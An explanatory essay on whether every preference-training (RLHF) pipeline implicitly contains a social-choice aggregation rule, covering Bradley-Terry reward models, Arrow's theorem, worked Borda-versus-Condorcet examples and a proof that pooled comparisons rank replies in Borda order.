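# Whether every preference-training pipeline already contains an aggregation rule

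## How preference training works and what an aggregation rule is

Preference training is a stage in making a language model. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to adjust the model so that it gives more replies of the preferred kind. These people are called raters, though much of the technical literature calls them annotators or labellers. The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

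Raters often disagree about what makes a good reply, yet preference training turns their conflicting judgments into one model with one set of tendencies. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, philosophers and mathematicians, studies how the preferences or votes of many people can yield one collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that fitting one model to feedback from diverse people already combines their preferences, though in an opaque way. A stronger version of the claim is that every preference-training pipeline contains an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it. An aggregation rule is a function that takes the judgments of several people and returns one collective result.

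### From prompts to comparisons

A language model begins as a base model, which is trained on a very large amount of writing to continue text. All later training is called post-training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and learns the question-and-answer format. Preference training comes next and largely concerns style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

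*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that two openly documented pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, use the three methods in that order. For OLMo 3, however, a GPT model rather than a person judged 125,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs. Developers who only want better reasoning or better agents often leave preference training out, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026). The question of aggregation therefore concerns the part of post-training where somebody's opinion has to substitute for a correct answer.

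*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect preferences, OpenAI started with about 33,000 prompts. Customers had typed most of these into its test interface, and raters had written the rest. A model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning then produced several candidate replies to each prompt.

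About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test then ranked the candidate replies, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four replies give 6 and nine give 36. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Carelessness doesn't obviously explain this much disagreement, because researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project had agreed with each other at the same rate.

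### The reward model

The comparisons go into a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reply's score. To get from "this one is better" to a score, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two replies to it, and r(x, y) is the score of reply y. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance for either reply, a gap of 1 about 73% for the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding ten to every score would change none of these predictions, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a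 zero point. They set it at the average score of the answers that raters had written as demonstrations.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises a loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log σ( r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻) )

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, N for the number of comparisons, y⁺ for the reply the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other one. The sum runs over the whole dataset. The loss for a comparison is small when the network scores the preferred reply well above the other, and large when it ranks them the wrong way round. For example, a score gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 in the right direction and 2.13 in the wrong one. Training adjusts θ in small steps until the total loss stops falling.

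Ouyang and colleagues found that the network overfitted when they shuffled all comparisons together, so they instead kept each prompt's comparisons in a single batch and averaged over them. As a side effect, a prompt with nine replies counts for no more than a prompt with four, even though it yields six times as many comparisons.

Each entry in the dataset holds a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. The loss doesn't take into account who the rater was. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply one score, and if raters disagree about a pair, it treats their answers like repeated tosses of one weighted coin. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as assuming that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of a truth they share. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues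 fitted this way predicted the choices of the raters who supplied the training data about 72% of the time, roughly as often as those raters agreed with one another.

### From scores to a trained model

The last step changes the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over replies to each prompt, the model is called a policy, with the symbol π. The developer looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

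maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the new policy's replies. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and the number β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what raters compared, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

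Reinforcement learning does the actual optimising: the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's replies and repeat the cycle. If the optimisation went perfectly, the result would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

so that each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with its score. Take two replies that start out equally likely and whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1 the better-scoring reply ends up with 73% of the probability they share. With β = 0.2 it gets more than 99%. For this reason, as Halpern and colleagues warn, an error that looks minor in the scores can become large in the policy.

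Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which rearranges the last formula to write the score of a reply as β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two replies to the same prompt. The developer can then substitute this expression for the score in the Bradley-Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

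### What counts as an aggregation rule

In social choice theory, each individual in a group ranks a set of alternatives, and the list of everyone's rankings is called a profile. An aggregation rule assigns a collective result to every possible profile. The result may be a ranking, a single winner, or a probability of winning for each alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes an aggregation rule, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, from the instructions that produce the mapping. Two committees with different written procedures have the same aggregation rule if the same votes would always lead both to the same decision. By the same reasoning, a committee with no written procedure can have a rule if its decisions depend on the votes in some regular way.

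The definition is also broad. If three voters each choose between two alternatives and the result can be a tie, there are eight possible profiles and three possible results for each, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules. One of them always copies the first voter, and another returns the same result however anyone votes. Knowing that a procedure has an aggregation rule is therefore little help in judging it, so theorists sort the rules by the conditions they meet.

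Two conditions matter most for what follows. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if voters swap ballots, so only the number of ballots of each kind counts. This excludes the rule that copies the first voter. Unanimity, which economists call the weak Pareto principle, requires that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the result ranks the first above the second. This excludes a rule that gives the same result whatever the ballots are.

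Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that meets four conditions. The rule must handle every combination of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both alternatives alike. If a voter shifts toward one alternative, the shift must also break a tie in that alternative's favour and never count against it.

### Arrow's theorem

The natural way to extend majority rule to three alternatives is to compare them two at a time and see which of the two more people prefer. An alternative that wins all of its comparisons is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked on voting in eighteenth-century France. Condorcet found that there may be no such winner. Suppose one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three voters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y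 to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, asked in 1951 whether some other rule could avoid such trouble. He wanted a rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, his conditions come to this:

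- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a proper ranking, possibly with ties but never with a circle.
- The rule respects unanimity.
- The collective order of two alternatives depends only on how individuals order those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives. Majority comparison does not always produce a proper ranking, and most familiar voting methods violate independence. Collective decisions can still work in some settings. For instance, if the alternatives lie on a line from left to right and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own favourite, majority comparison produces no circles.

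Arrow's framework also uses only rankings, so a mild preference counts the same as a passionate one. People have argued about this restriction ever since. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to include information about how much each person gains or loses. A plain comparison of two replies fits Arrow's original framework, since the rater records which reply is better but not by how much.

### Five raters and three replies

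Two rules that satisfy anonymity and unanimity will come up repeatedly. The Copeland rule ranks alternatives by how many others they beat by majority. The Borda count ranks them by points. With three alternatives, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. An alternative's total equals the number of times a voter prefers it to another alternative, counted over all voters and pairs. Its Borda score can therefore also be expressed as how often a voter prefers it to another alternative drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues use this form to connect the Borda count to reward models, which under idealised conditions rank replies by Borda score when all raters' comparisons go into one dataset.

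The choice of rule can reverse the final ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which the Borda count and instant runoff (repeatedly eliminate the option with the fewest first-place votes) produce exactly opposite rankings. Another respectable method produces a third ranking. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls the choice of method "itself a value judgment" for this reason.

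A smaller example also shows how Borda can disagree with the majority. It is adapted from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which used colours as the alternatives. Here, five raters each compare all three replies to one prompt, A, B and C, although real raters see only a tiny share of the replies a model could give.

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
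|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |

Counting who prefers what to what gives the following.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda points | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |

A comes first under the Borda rule, with 7 points against 6 for B and 2 for C. But three of the five raters prefer B to both A and C, so B is the Condorcet winner and also comes first under the Copeland rule. Borda and Copeland both rank A above C, as all five raters do.

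A leads only because C is included. All five raters prefer A to C, but only three prefer B to C, and those two extra votes outweigh A's one-vote loss to B. Without C, the Borda count gives B three points and A two. The order flips even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B, which is what it means for a rule to violate independence.

People disagree about which reply should win. The argument for B is that it would beat any other reply in a head-to-head vote. The argument for A is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank B last. Borda and Condorcet already disagreed about this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists present-day theorists on both sides.

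## The argument, premise by premise

The five raters in the last example disagree about replies A and B, and a developer who trains one model on their judgments will end up favouring one of the two. People who say that every preference-training pipeline contains an aggregation rule are generalising from cases like this. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Preference training turns many people's judgments into one model.
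2. Where the judgments conflict, the procedure settles the conflict, and so acts as an aggregation rule.
3. Other procedures would settle it differently on the same judgments.
4. The difference favours some people or values over others, and so needs a justification.
5. Dropping the social choice framing leaves the procedure in place and removes only the scrutiny.

Under the social choice framing, combining conflicting judgments is a collective decision that should be judged by the standards of voting and welfare theory. Authors who accept the same premise often attach different conditions to it.

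### Many judgments, one model

Premise 1 closely describes the recipe that Ouyang and colleagues used. It has exceptions, such as a developer who trains a separate model for each user.

Premise 2 is more contested because, in a rival statistical account of the training, conflicting answers are only noise. Halpern and colleagues accept this account where raters largely agree, but hold that reward modelling becomes preference aggregation when annotators "inherently disagree". Likewise, Conitzer and colleagues allege "rather intransparent or flawed" aggregation only where the training data come from diverse sources.

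Three of the five raters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. The loss function produces the same scores whether those two were careless or had different values, but the standard for judging the result changes. The procedure should be judged by whether it finds the better reply if the disagreement is error, and by whether it treats the raters, or the people they stand for, acceptably if they have different values. Voting theory is relevant to the first case too, since Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on "epistemic democracy", which studies voting as a way to settle questions of fact. The procedure settles the conflict in both cases, but calling the result a collective decision about values requires evidence that the raters' values differ.

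### The same judgments, a different winner

The five-rater example is enough to support premise 3. If the developer pools all the comparisons, the reward model ranks replies by Borda score under idealised conditions, and A comes first. But according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects first reduce the answers for each pair of replies to a single majority label. Fitting the same reward model to those labels gives the Copeland ranking instead, and B comes first. The raters' answers are the same in both cases, and the developer may think of the extra step as cleaning up noisy data.

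Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives an example in which the strength of preferences matters. Several models each train on their own preference data while observing one another, and "nobody writes down the rule by which the competing preferences are combined". One model scores reply P at 6 and reply Q at 0. Two others each score P at 0 and Q at 1. The pattern of who observes whom gives the first model a quarter of the influence and the other two a combined three quarters.

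Suppose each model measures quality against a fixed standard, so that the size of the scores counts. P then gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and Q gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so all three models converge on P. Now suppose each model instead scores a reply by how often it would beat the replies currently favoured by the models it observes. Only the probability of winning counts, and it can't exceed 1, so the first model can put P at most 0.5 above an even chance, which contributes at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other two prefer Q with probability 0.73, or 0.23 above even, which contributes 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, so all three converge on Q.

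This network of models differs from the usual pipeline. In ordinary RLHF, as Vojnović notes, fitting the reward model to the labels combines the preferences. The majority-label example is therefore more direct evidence about current practice. The network shows that an engineering choice can also decide whether one strong preference outweighs two mild ones.

### Why a difference would need a justification

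Premise 4 is an ethical claim, and no theorem about voting rules can prove it. Its fullest defence is Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which examines proposals to have an AI learn its ethics from society. One is coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they were as smart as the AI. Such proposals attract designers who don't want to impose their own values on everyone else.

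Baum replies that society has no single aggregate view for the AI to find. Designers have to make three decisions, and each affects which view emerges:

- **Standing:** whose values count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those values are.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine them.

Measurement alone can change the result enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from the researchers' procedures.

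Designers also cannot ask society to make these decisions for them, because they would first need to settle whose answers to count and how to count them. Baum (2024) explains this circularity in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. Someone has to choose a starting point and defend it on other grounds.

Baum's best example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene. People who interacted with Tay more had more influence over it, which Baum calls a "vote early and often" principle. Giving each person an equal say might have produced a better chatbot. Baum sees no sign that Microsoft meant Tay to learn ethics from its users, so this is an aggregation rule that had obvious consequences even though nobody chose it.

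This defence does not match the earlier premises, though, because they concern raters and Baum is concerned with everyone whose values might count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment a problem of social choice when an AI's decisions affect more than one person. A chatbot mostly affects its users and the people they deal with, few of whom are raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) says that a reward model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

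A developer could therefore agree that training aggregates the contractors' judgments and still deny owing them an equal say, because they are doing a paid job, often to written instructions. The developer would then owe the people affected an explanation of why these contractors' judgments, weighted in this way, are a good guide to what those people need. How much justification is due also depends on the subject, since disagreement among raters about abortion is a bigger problem than disagreement about bullet points.

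### Dropping the framing

An and Du (2026) support Premise 5 most forcefully in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting rules and other collective mechanisms that developers train from data. They write that developers already train reward models "whether or not designers acknowledge their implicit social-choice content", often without explicit scrutiny of the values involved. Halpern and colleagues complain more mildly that describing reward learning as statistical estimation "obscures the reconciliation process" by making a choice of rule look like a technical detail.

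By contrast, Wojtowicz and colleagues say that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. This is compatible with the claim that RLHF already contains an answer, because developers can avoid asking the question while their procedure still combines preferences in one way rather than another. Wojtowicz and colleagues also say that RLHF has poor social choice guarantees, which would make little sense if it didn't combine preferences.

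Baum agrees that designers can't avoid decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. But he argues that designers who build in a fixed ethical theory face similar decisions, such as whether to count future generations or AIs. He concludes that attention should go to those decisions rather than to whether the AI uses social choice. If he is right, a developer could examine the important decisions carefully without framing them as social choice.

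### Three strengths of the conclusion

The phrase "already contains an aggregation rule" can express three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The bare claim is that training computes some function from people's judgments to a model. This follows almost directly from what training is, provided everything else stays fixed, including the prompts, the candidate replies, the starting model and any random numbers.

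The named-rule claim is that the function is a known rule whose properties theorists have already worked out. It requires a proof for each training method, under stated assumptions. The best-known result links pooled comparisons to the Borda count.

The concealment claim is that people who refuse the social choice framing hide the aggregation rule from themselves or others. Supporting it would take evidence about what developers and their critics examine, discuss and publish, which a theorem about Borda scores can't provide.

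Authors often move between these claims. An and Du write that "every preference-learning or direct-alignment objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule". Elsewhere in the same review, they say that "many" machine learning systems implement social choice mechanisms, and that the aggregation in RLHF "resembles" rules such as Borda. Their table of training objectives lists the usual reward-model loss as "Borda-like scoring" and direct preference optimisation as a tournament solution, which picks winners from a record of which alternative beats which. They say that whether direct preference optimisation respects unanimity or selects a Condorcet winner depends on how developers sample the replies and run the comparisons. It is therefore safe to make the bare claim about every pipeline, but the named-rule claim is well supported only for some methods.

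Other authors are more cautious. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, say only that value alignment tends to rely on social aggregation, "often implicitly or indirectly". *Differential Voting* (2026) treats the identity of the rule as an open question, and proposes loss functions that would let developers choose the rule deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues suggest instead having several people rank the same replies, merging their rankings with a voting rule chosen in advance, and training the reward model on the merged ranking. Both proposals assume that developers have real alternatives to the present rule.

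Seth Baum's later paper seems to contradict all three claims. Baum wrote in 2024 that actual AI social choice systems were uncommon and mainly for research, although a great many people were by then using chatbots trained with RLHF. The disagreement is largely about definitions, since Baum was counting systems designed to match the combined values of society, while An and Du count any system that combines preferences, whatever its designers intended. The broader definition makes the claim much easier to establish, but it may also make the claim uninformative.

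### The charge of triviality

The formal definition of an aggregation rule also covers rules that copy one voter and rules that ignore the votes. A critic can object that if all of these count, "every pipeline contains an aggregation rule" means only that every pipeline has inputs and an output. The claim would be true even of a developer who took one rater's advice and discarded the rest.

Theorists deliberately count bad rules as aggregation rules. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets his other conditions, and he could not have stated that result if dictatorships didn't count as rules. Some variants of dictatorship have desirable properties. In a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one person and the group does what that person wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in their model this rule respects unanimity and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. They also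 show that, under idealised assumptions, ordinary RLHF can have the same average effect on people's welfare as a random dictatorship. These assumptions include that raters answer without noise and that each supplies the same share of the answers to every question.

That still leaves open what the claim says about a particular pipeline. Four simple cases help to show where it has content.

When a single rater supplies all the comparisons, the bare claim holds, but there are no conflicts between people to settle. Voting rules that respect unanimity all return that person's own ranking, and Vojnović's network reduces to ordinary training of one model when it has only one member. The rater may still be inconsistent, but that is a problem of measurement within one person. Baum mentions an environmentalist who drives fast, so a car learning from her behaviour would speed, while a car learning from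 her stated opinions would save energy. Baum is willing to describe alignment to one individual as social choice in which only that individual has standing. The description is coherent, but the only interesting question left is why this person was the one to ask.

A pipeline has an aggregation rule even when its raters all agree, because a rule covers judgments that people might have given as well as those they did give, just as an election can have a tie-breaking clause without having a tie. Premise 3 fails on these particular judgments, however, since any rule that respects unanimity gives the same result. Baum writes, "Where measurement yields consensus, aggregation is irrelevant," and Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise see no social conflict to resolve when everyone has the same preferences.

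This works only if the raters agree about every pair of replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. The proof concerns a simplified reward model that computes every score from the same few adjustable weights, so fitting the comparisons of other replies can shift the weights enough to reverse the ranking the raters agreed on. Complete agreement is also rare in practice. Ouyang's contractors, for instance, often disagreed.

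Suppose a developer collects comparisons and never uses them. The model is the same whatever the raters said, so the procedure is a constant function, which still meets the formal definition of an aggregation rule. However, it does not resolve conflicts among the raters in any useful sense, and it would respect a unanimous preference only by luck.

Ordinary pipelines can come close to this if β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is so large that the ratings hardly change the model. With β = 100, if two replies are equally likely under the starting model and one scores 1 point higher, training raises that reply's share of their combined probability to barely over 50%.

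It is better to say that this pipeline doesn't aggregate its raters' judgments, and to criticise the developer for ignoring them, than to rescue the claim by saying that the developer is now the only voter. Baum does say that when one person builds an AI and decides its ethics alone, only that person has standing. But if any procedure can become social choice by changing who counts as a voter after the fact, no pipeline could count against the claim.

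**A separate model for each user.** If each user's model learns only from that user, no procedure has to reconcile different users' preferences. Similarly, Vojnović finds that in the version of the network where each model keeps its own starting point and standard of quality, the models never interact and the group reaches no collective result. Separate models are therefore a counterexample to the claim that every pipeline settles conflicts between people.

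In practice, personalisation is less separate than that. A single user gives too few comparisons to train a whole reward model, so developers typically describe users with a small set of shared components and estimate how much weight each user gives to each one. Halpern and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. Other people's judgments help shape the shared components, so personalisation still involves some aggregation. An and Du make a related point when they write that pluralistic methods change the electorate without in themselves solving the problems of aggregation.

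Separate models also leave out anyone who isn't the user. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants, even though people outside the car breathe its pollution. A study he cites found that the programming of such cars could change their energy use per mile by 13%. Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate models to splitting up for dinner when a group can't agree on a restaurant. Splitting up may suit everyone, but a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and several AIs with different goals could come into conflict.

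### What remains of the claim

"Every pipeline" is too strong, but these cases suggest a narrower claim. A pipeline settles disagreements by an aggregation rule when several people's judgments affect the same model, or shared parts of several models, and the result would change if enough of those people changed their answers. The rule makes a practical difference when their judgments conflict. Standard RLHF with a group of human raters meets these conditions. Training on one person's comparisons doesn't, and neither does a model that ignores its raters or a set of fully separate models.

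The narrower claim leads to questions whose answers differ between pipelines, such as whether a given pipeline satisfies anonymity and unanimity. Failing one of these conditions isn't always a fault. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers may have good reason to give experienced raters more weight, which violates anonymity. That weighting is a choice that others can identify and dispute, but the bare claim that training computes some function would not reveal it.

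## What pooling comparisons does to disagreement

Identifying which aggregation rule a pipeline implements requires a proof. The most familiar training method fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to pooled comparisons, and there is a short proof that the model's scores follow the Borda order.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a single prompt. The developer draws candidate replies from some distribution D, so D(z) is the chance of drawing reply z. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer reply y to reply z, and count a reply against itself as a tie, with a share of one half. The Borda score of y is then

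Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z)

where the sum runs over all candidates z.

If the developer had unlimited comparisons, the recorded share of votes for y over z would equal P(y ≻ z). The training loss would turn into what Halpern and colleagues call the population loss:

L(r) = − Σ Σ D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The double sum runs over all ordered pairs of candidates. The theorem is that if finite scores r minimise this loss, then r(y) > r(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z).

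The proof starts with one pair. Suppose a share p of the raters prefer y to z, and write t for the score gap r(y) − r(z). Leaving aside how often the pair comes up, its contribution to the loss is −p · log σ(t) − (1 − p) · log σ(−t). Since the slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), the slope of this contribution is

−p · (1 − σ(t)) + (1 − p) · σ(t) = σ(t) − p

This is the predicted share of votes for y minus the actual share. If the reward model predicts too many votes for y, a smaller gap lowers the loss, and if it predicts too few, a larger gap does.

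Next, change the score of y and hold all the others still. The gap between y and every opponent moves by the same amount, so the slope of the whole loss adds up the slopes of y's pairs, each weighted by how often the pair occurs:

∂L / ∂r(y) = D(y) · Σ D(z) · [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z) ]

At the minimum this slope is zero for every reply. Dividing by D(y), which is positive for any reply the developer might draw, gives

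Σ D(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y)

With the best-fitting scores, the average win rate that the reward model predicts for each reply against a randomly drawn opponent equals the actual one. The scores can therefore be wrong about every pair, as long as each reply's errors cancel out across its opponents.

Let f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ( t − r(z) ), the predicted average win rate of a reply with score t. The function f is the same for all replies, and it always rises with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f( r(y) ) by the last equation, one reply has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

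At no point does the argument require that the raters agree or that the Bradley-Terry model describes them correctly. It does rely on three other conditions:

- **Unlimited data.** Otherwise the recorded shares differ from the raters' true shares by chance.
- **A free score for every reply.** The proof moves one score while holding the rest still. A neural network computes all its scores from shared weights, so it usually can't do that.
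- **A fixed way of drawing pairs.** Both replies in a pair come independently from D. The Borda score is itself an average over D, so different candidates can mean a different order.

Real pipelines satisfy these conditions only roughly, and when they fail the rule can change.

The theorem also assumes that the best scores are finite. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that this holds if, for every split of the items into two groups, at least one vote puts an item in the second group above an item in the first. A reply that never loses a vote breaks this condition, and the loss keeps falling as its score rises without limit. A common remedy is a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) · Σ r(y)². If all pairs are equally frequent, the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left side of the key equation. That term also rises with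 the score, so the two orders still agree.

### Fitting the five raters

Two of the five raters in the running example rank the replies A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B, with C set to 0. A scores highest, even though three of the five raters prefer B to A.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first reply | Share the fitted scores predict |
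|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% | 58% |
| B against C | 60% | 78% |
| A against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong by about 18 percentage points, and the prediction for A against B has the wrong majority. The average win rates are still correct. A's predicted rates of 58% and 82% average 70%, as do its actual rates of 40% and 100%. B's predicted and actual averages are both 60%, and C's are both 20%.

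This couldn't happen if A and B were the only candidates. *Differential Voting* points out that for a single pair, the best-fitting gap always has the same sign as the majority. Here the gap would be log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, in B's favour. The problem arises when one score for A has to account for A's results against both B and C.

Hamilton and colleagues describe how, when each pair meets a fixed number of times, the fitted scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend only on how many comparisons each item wins in total. The scores therefore lose information about which items each one beat. The five raters cast 15 votes in total. If we reverse one vote for B over A, one for A over C and one for C over B, each reply gains one win and loses one. The totals stay at 7, 6 and 2 and the fitted scores don't change, even though three votes out of five now favour A over B.

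A group of raters could have cast these altered votes: two who rank the replies A, B, C, two who rank them B, A, C, and one who ranks them C, A, B. The majority favourite is A in that group and B in the original group. Pooled training gives both groups the same reward model, so nobody could tell from the scores which reply the majority wanted.

Halpern and colleagues show that ideal training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that follows the Borda order. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely, and let β be the weight on staying close to the starting model. With β = 1, A ends up with 51% of the probability, B with 38% and C with 11%. With β = 0.2, A ends up with 82% and B with 18%. If B started out far more common than A, it could remain more common even though training favours A.

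Whether this outcome is bad depends on what one wants from a compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable replies over those that a narrow majority loves and others strongly dislike, while its critics object that it rewards blandness.

### From chess to chatbots

In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players fairly when they hadn't all played each other equally often. He assumed the formula now named after Bradley and Terry and looked for the playing strengths that made the recorded results most probable.

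According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo also proved that in a balanced tournament, where every player meets every other the same number of times, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total points, as long as the estimates are finite. The new method therefore changed the ranking only when the schedule was uneven. Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924, and the winner, Emanuel Lasker, later wrote to express appreciation.

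Other researchers paid little attention for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed the same model in 1952, and Lester Ford proved the total-points result again in 1957. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that among models that turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning, only this one always ranks players by total points. The proof above suggests why. With the logistic curve, the slope for a pair is the predicted share minus the actual share. With another curve, the slope would also include a weight that depends on the gap in strength, and a reply's raw errors would no longer have to cancel. The difference may be small in practice, since Hamilton and colleagues note that the logistic model and its main rival, which uses the normal curve, usually produce very similar fits.

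Halpern and colleagues say that the early authors assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true of the contests they studied. They credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the form of the theorem closest to the modern one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the theorem to AI training.

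### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem for hidden context in general, not only for disagreement between people. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, the day of the week, or a tired person's random lapses. The reward model has to average over all hidden context, and it does so by Borda score.

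Their illustration is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Many students gain slightly and a few lose a great deal, but the comparisons don't record the size of these gains and losses.

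Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of replies by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited supply of them. They also show that, under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every reply. Treating disagreement as noise is therefore safe when the noise affects all replies alike, which it doesn't in the Pell Grant example.

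Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda score in a form that shows how it treats strong preferences. For each reply, a rater contributes the percentile at which they would rank it among all candidates. A reply that would change one student's life can't rank higher than first, so it counts for no more than a reply that another student mildly prefers to all the others. The researchers don't see this as purely a defect, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

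Because the rule is Borda, raters can also gain by lying. If two of the three raters who favour B falsely reported that they prefer C to A, A's total would fall from 7 to 5, B's would stay at 6, and B would come first. The two raters would need a fair idea of how the others were going to vote.

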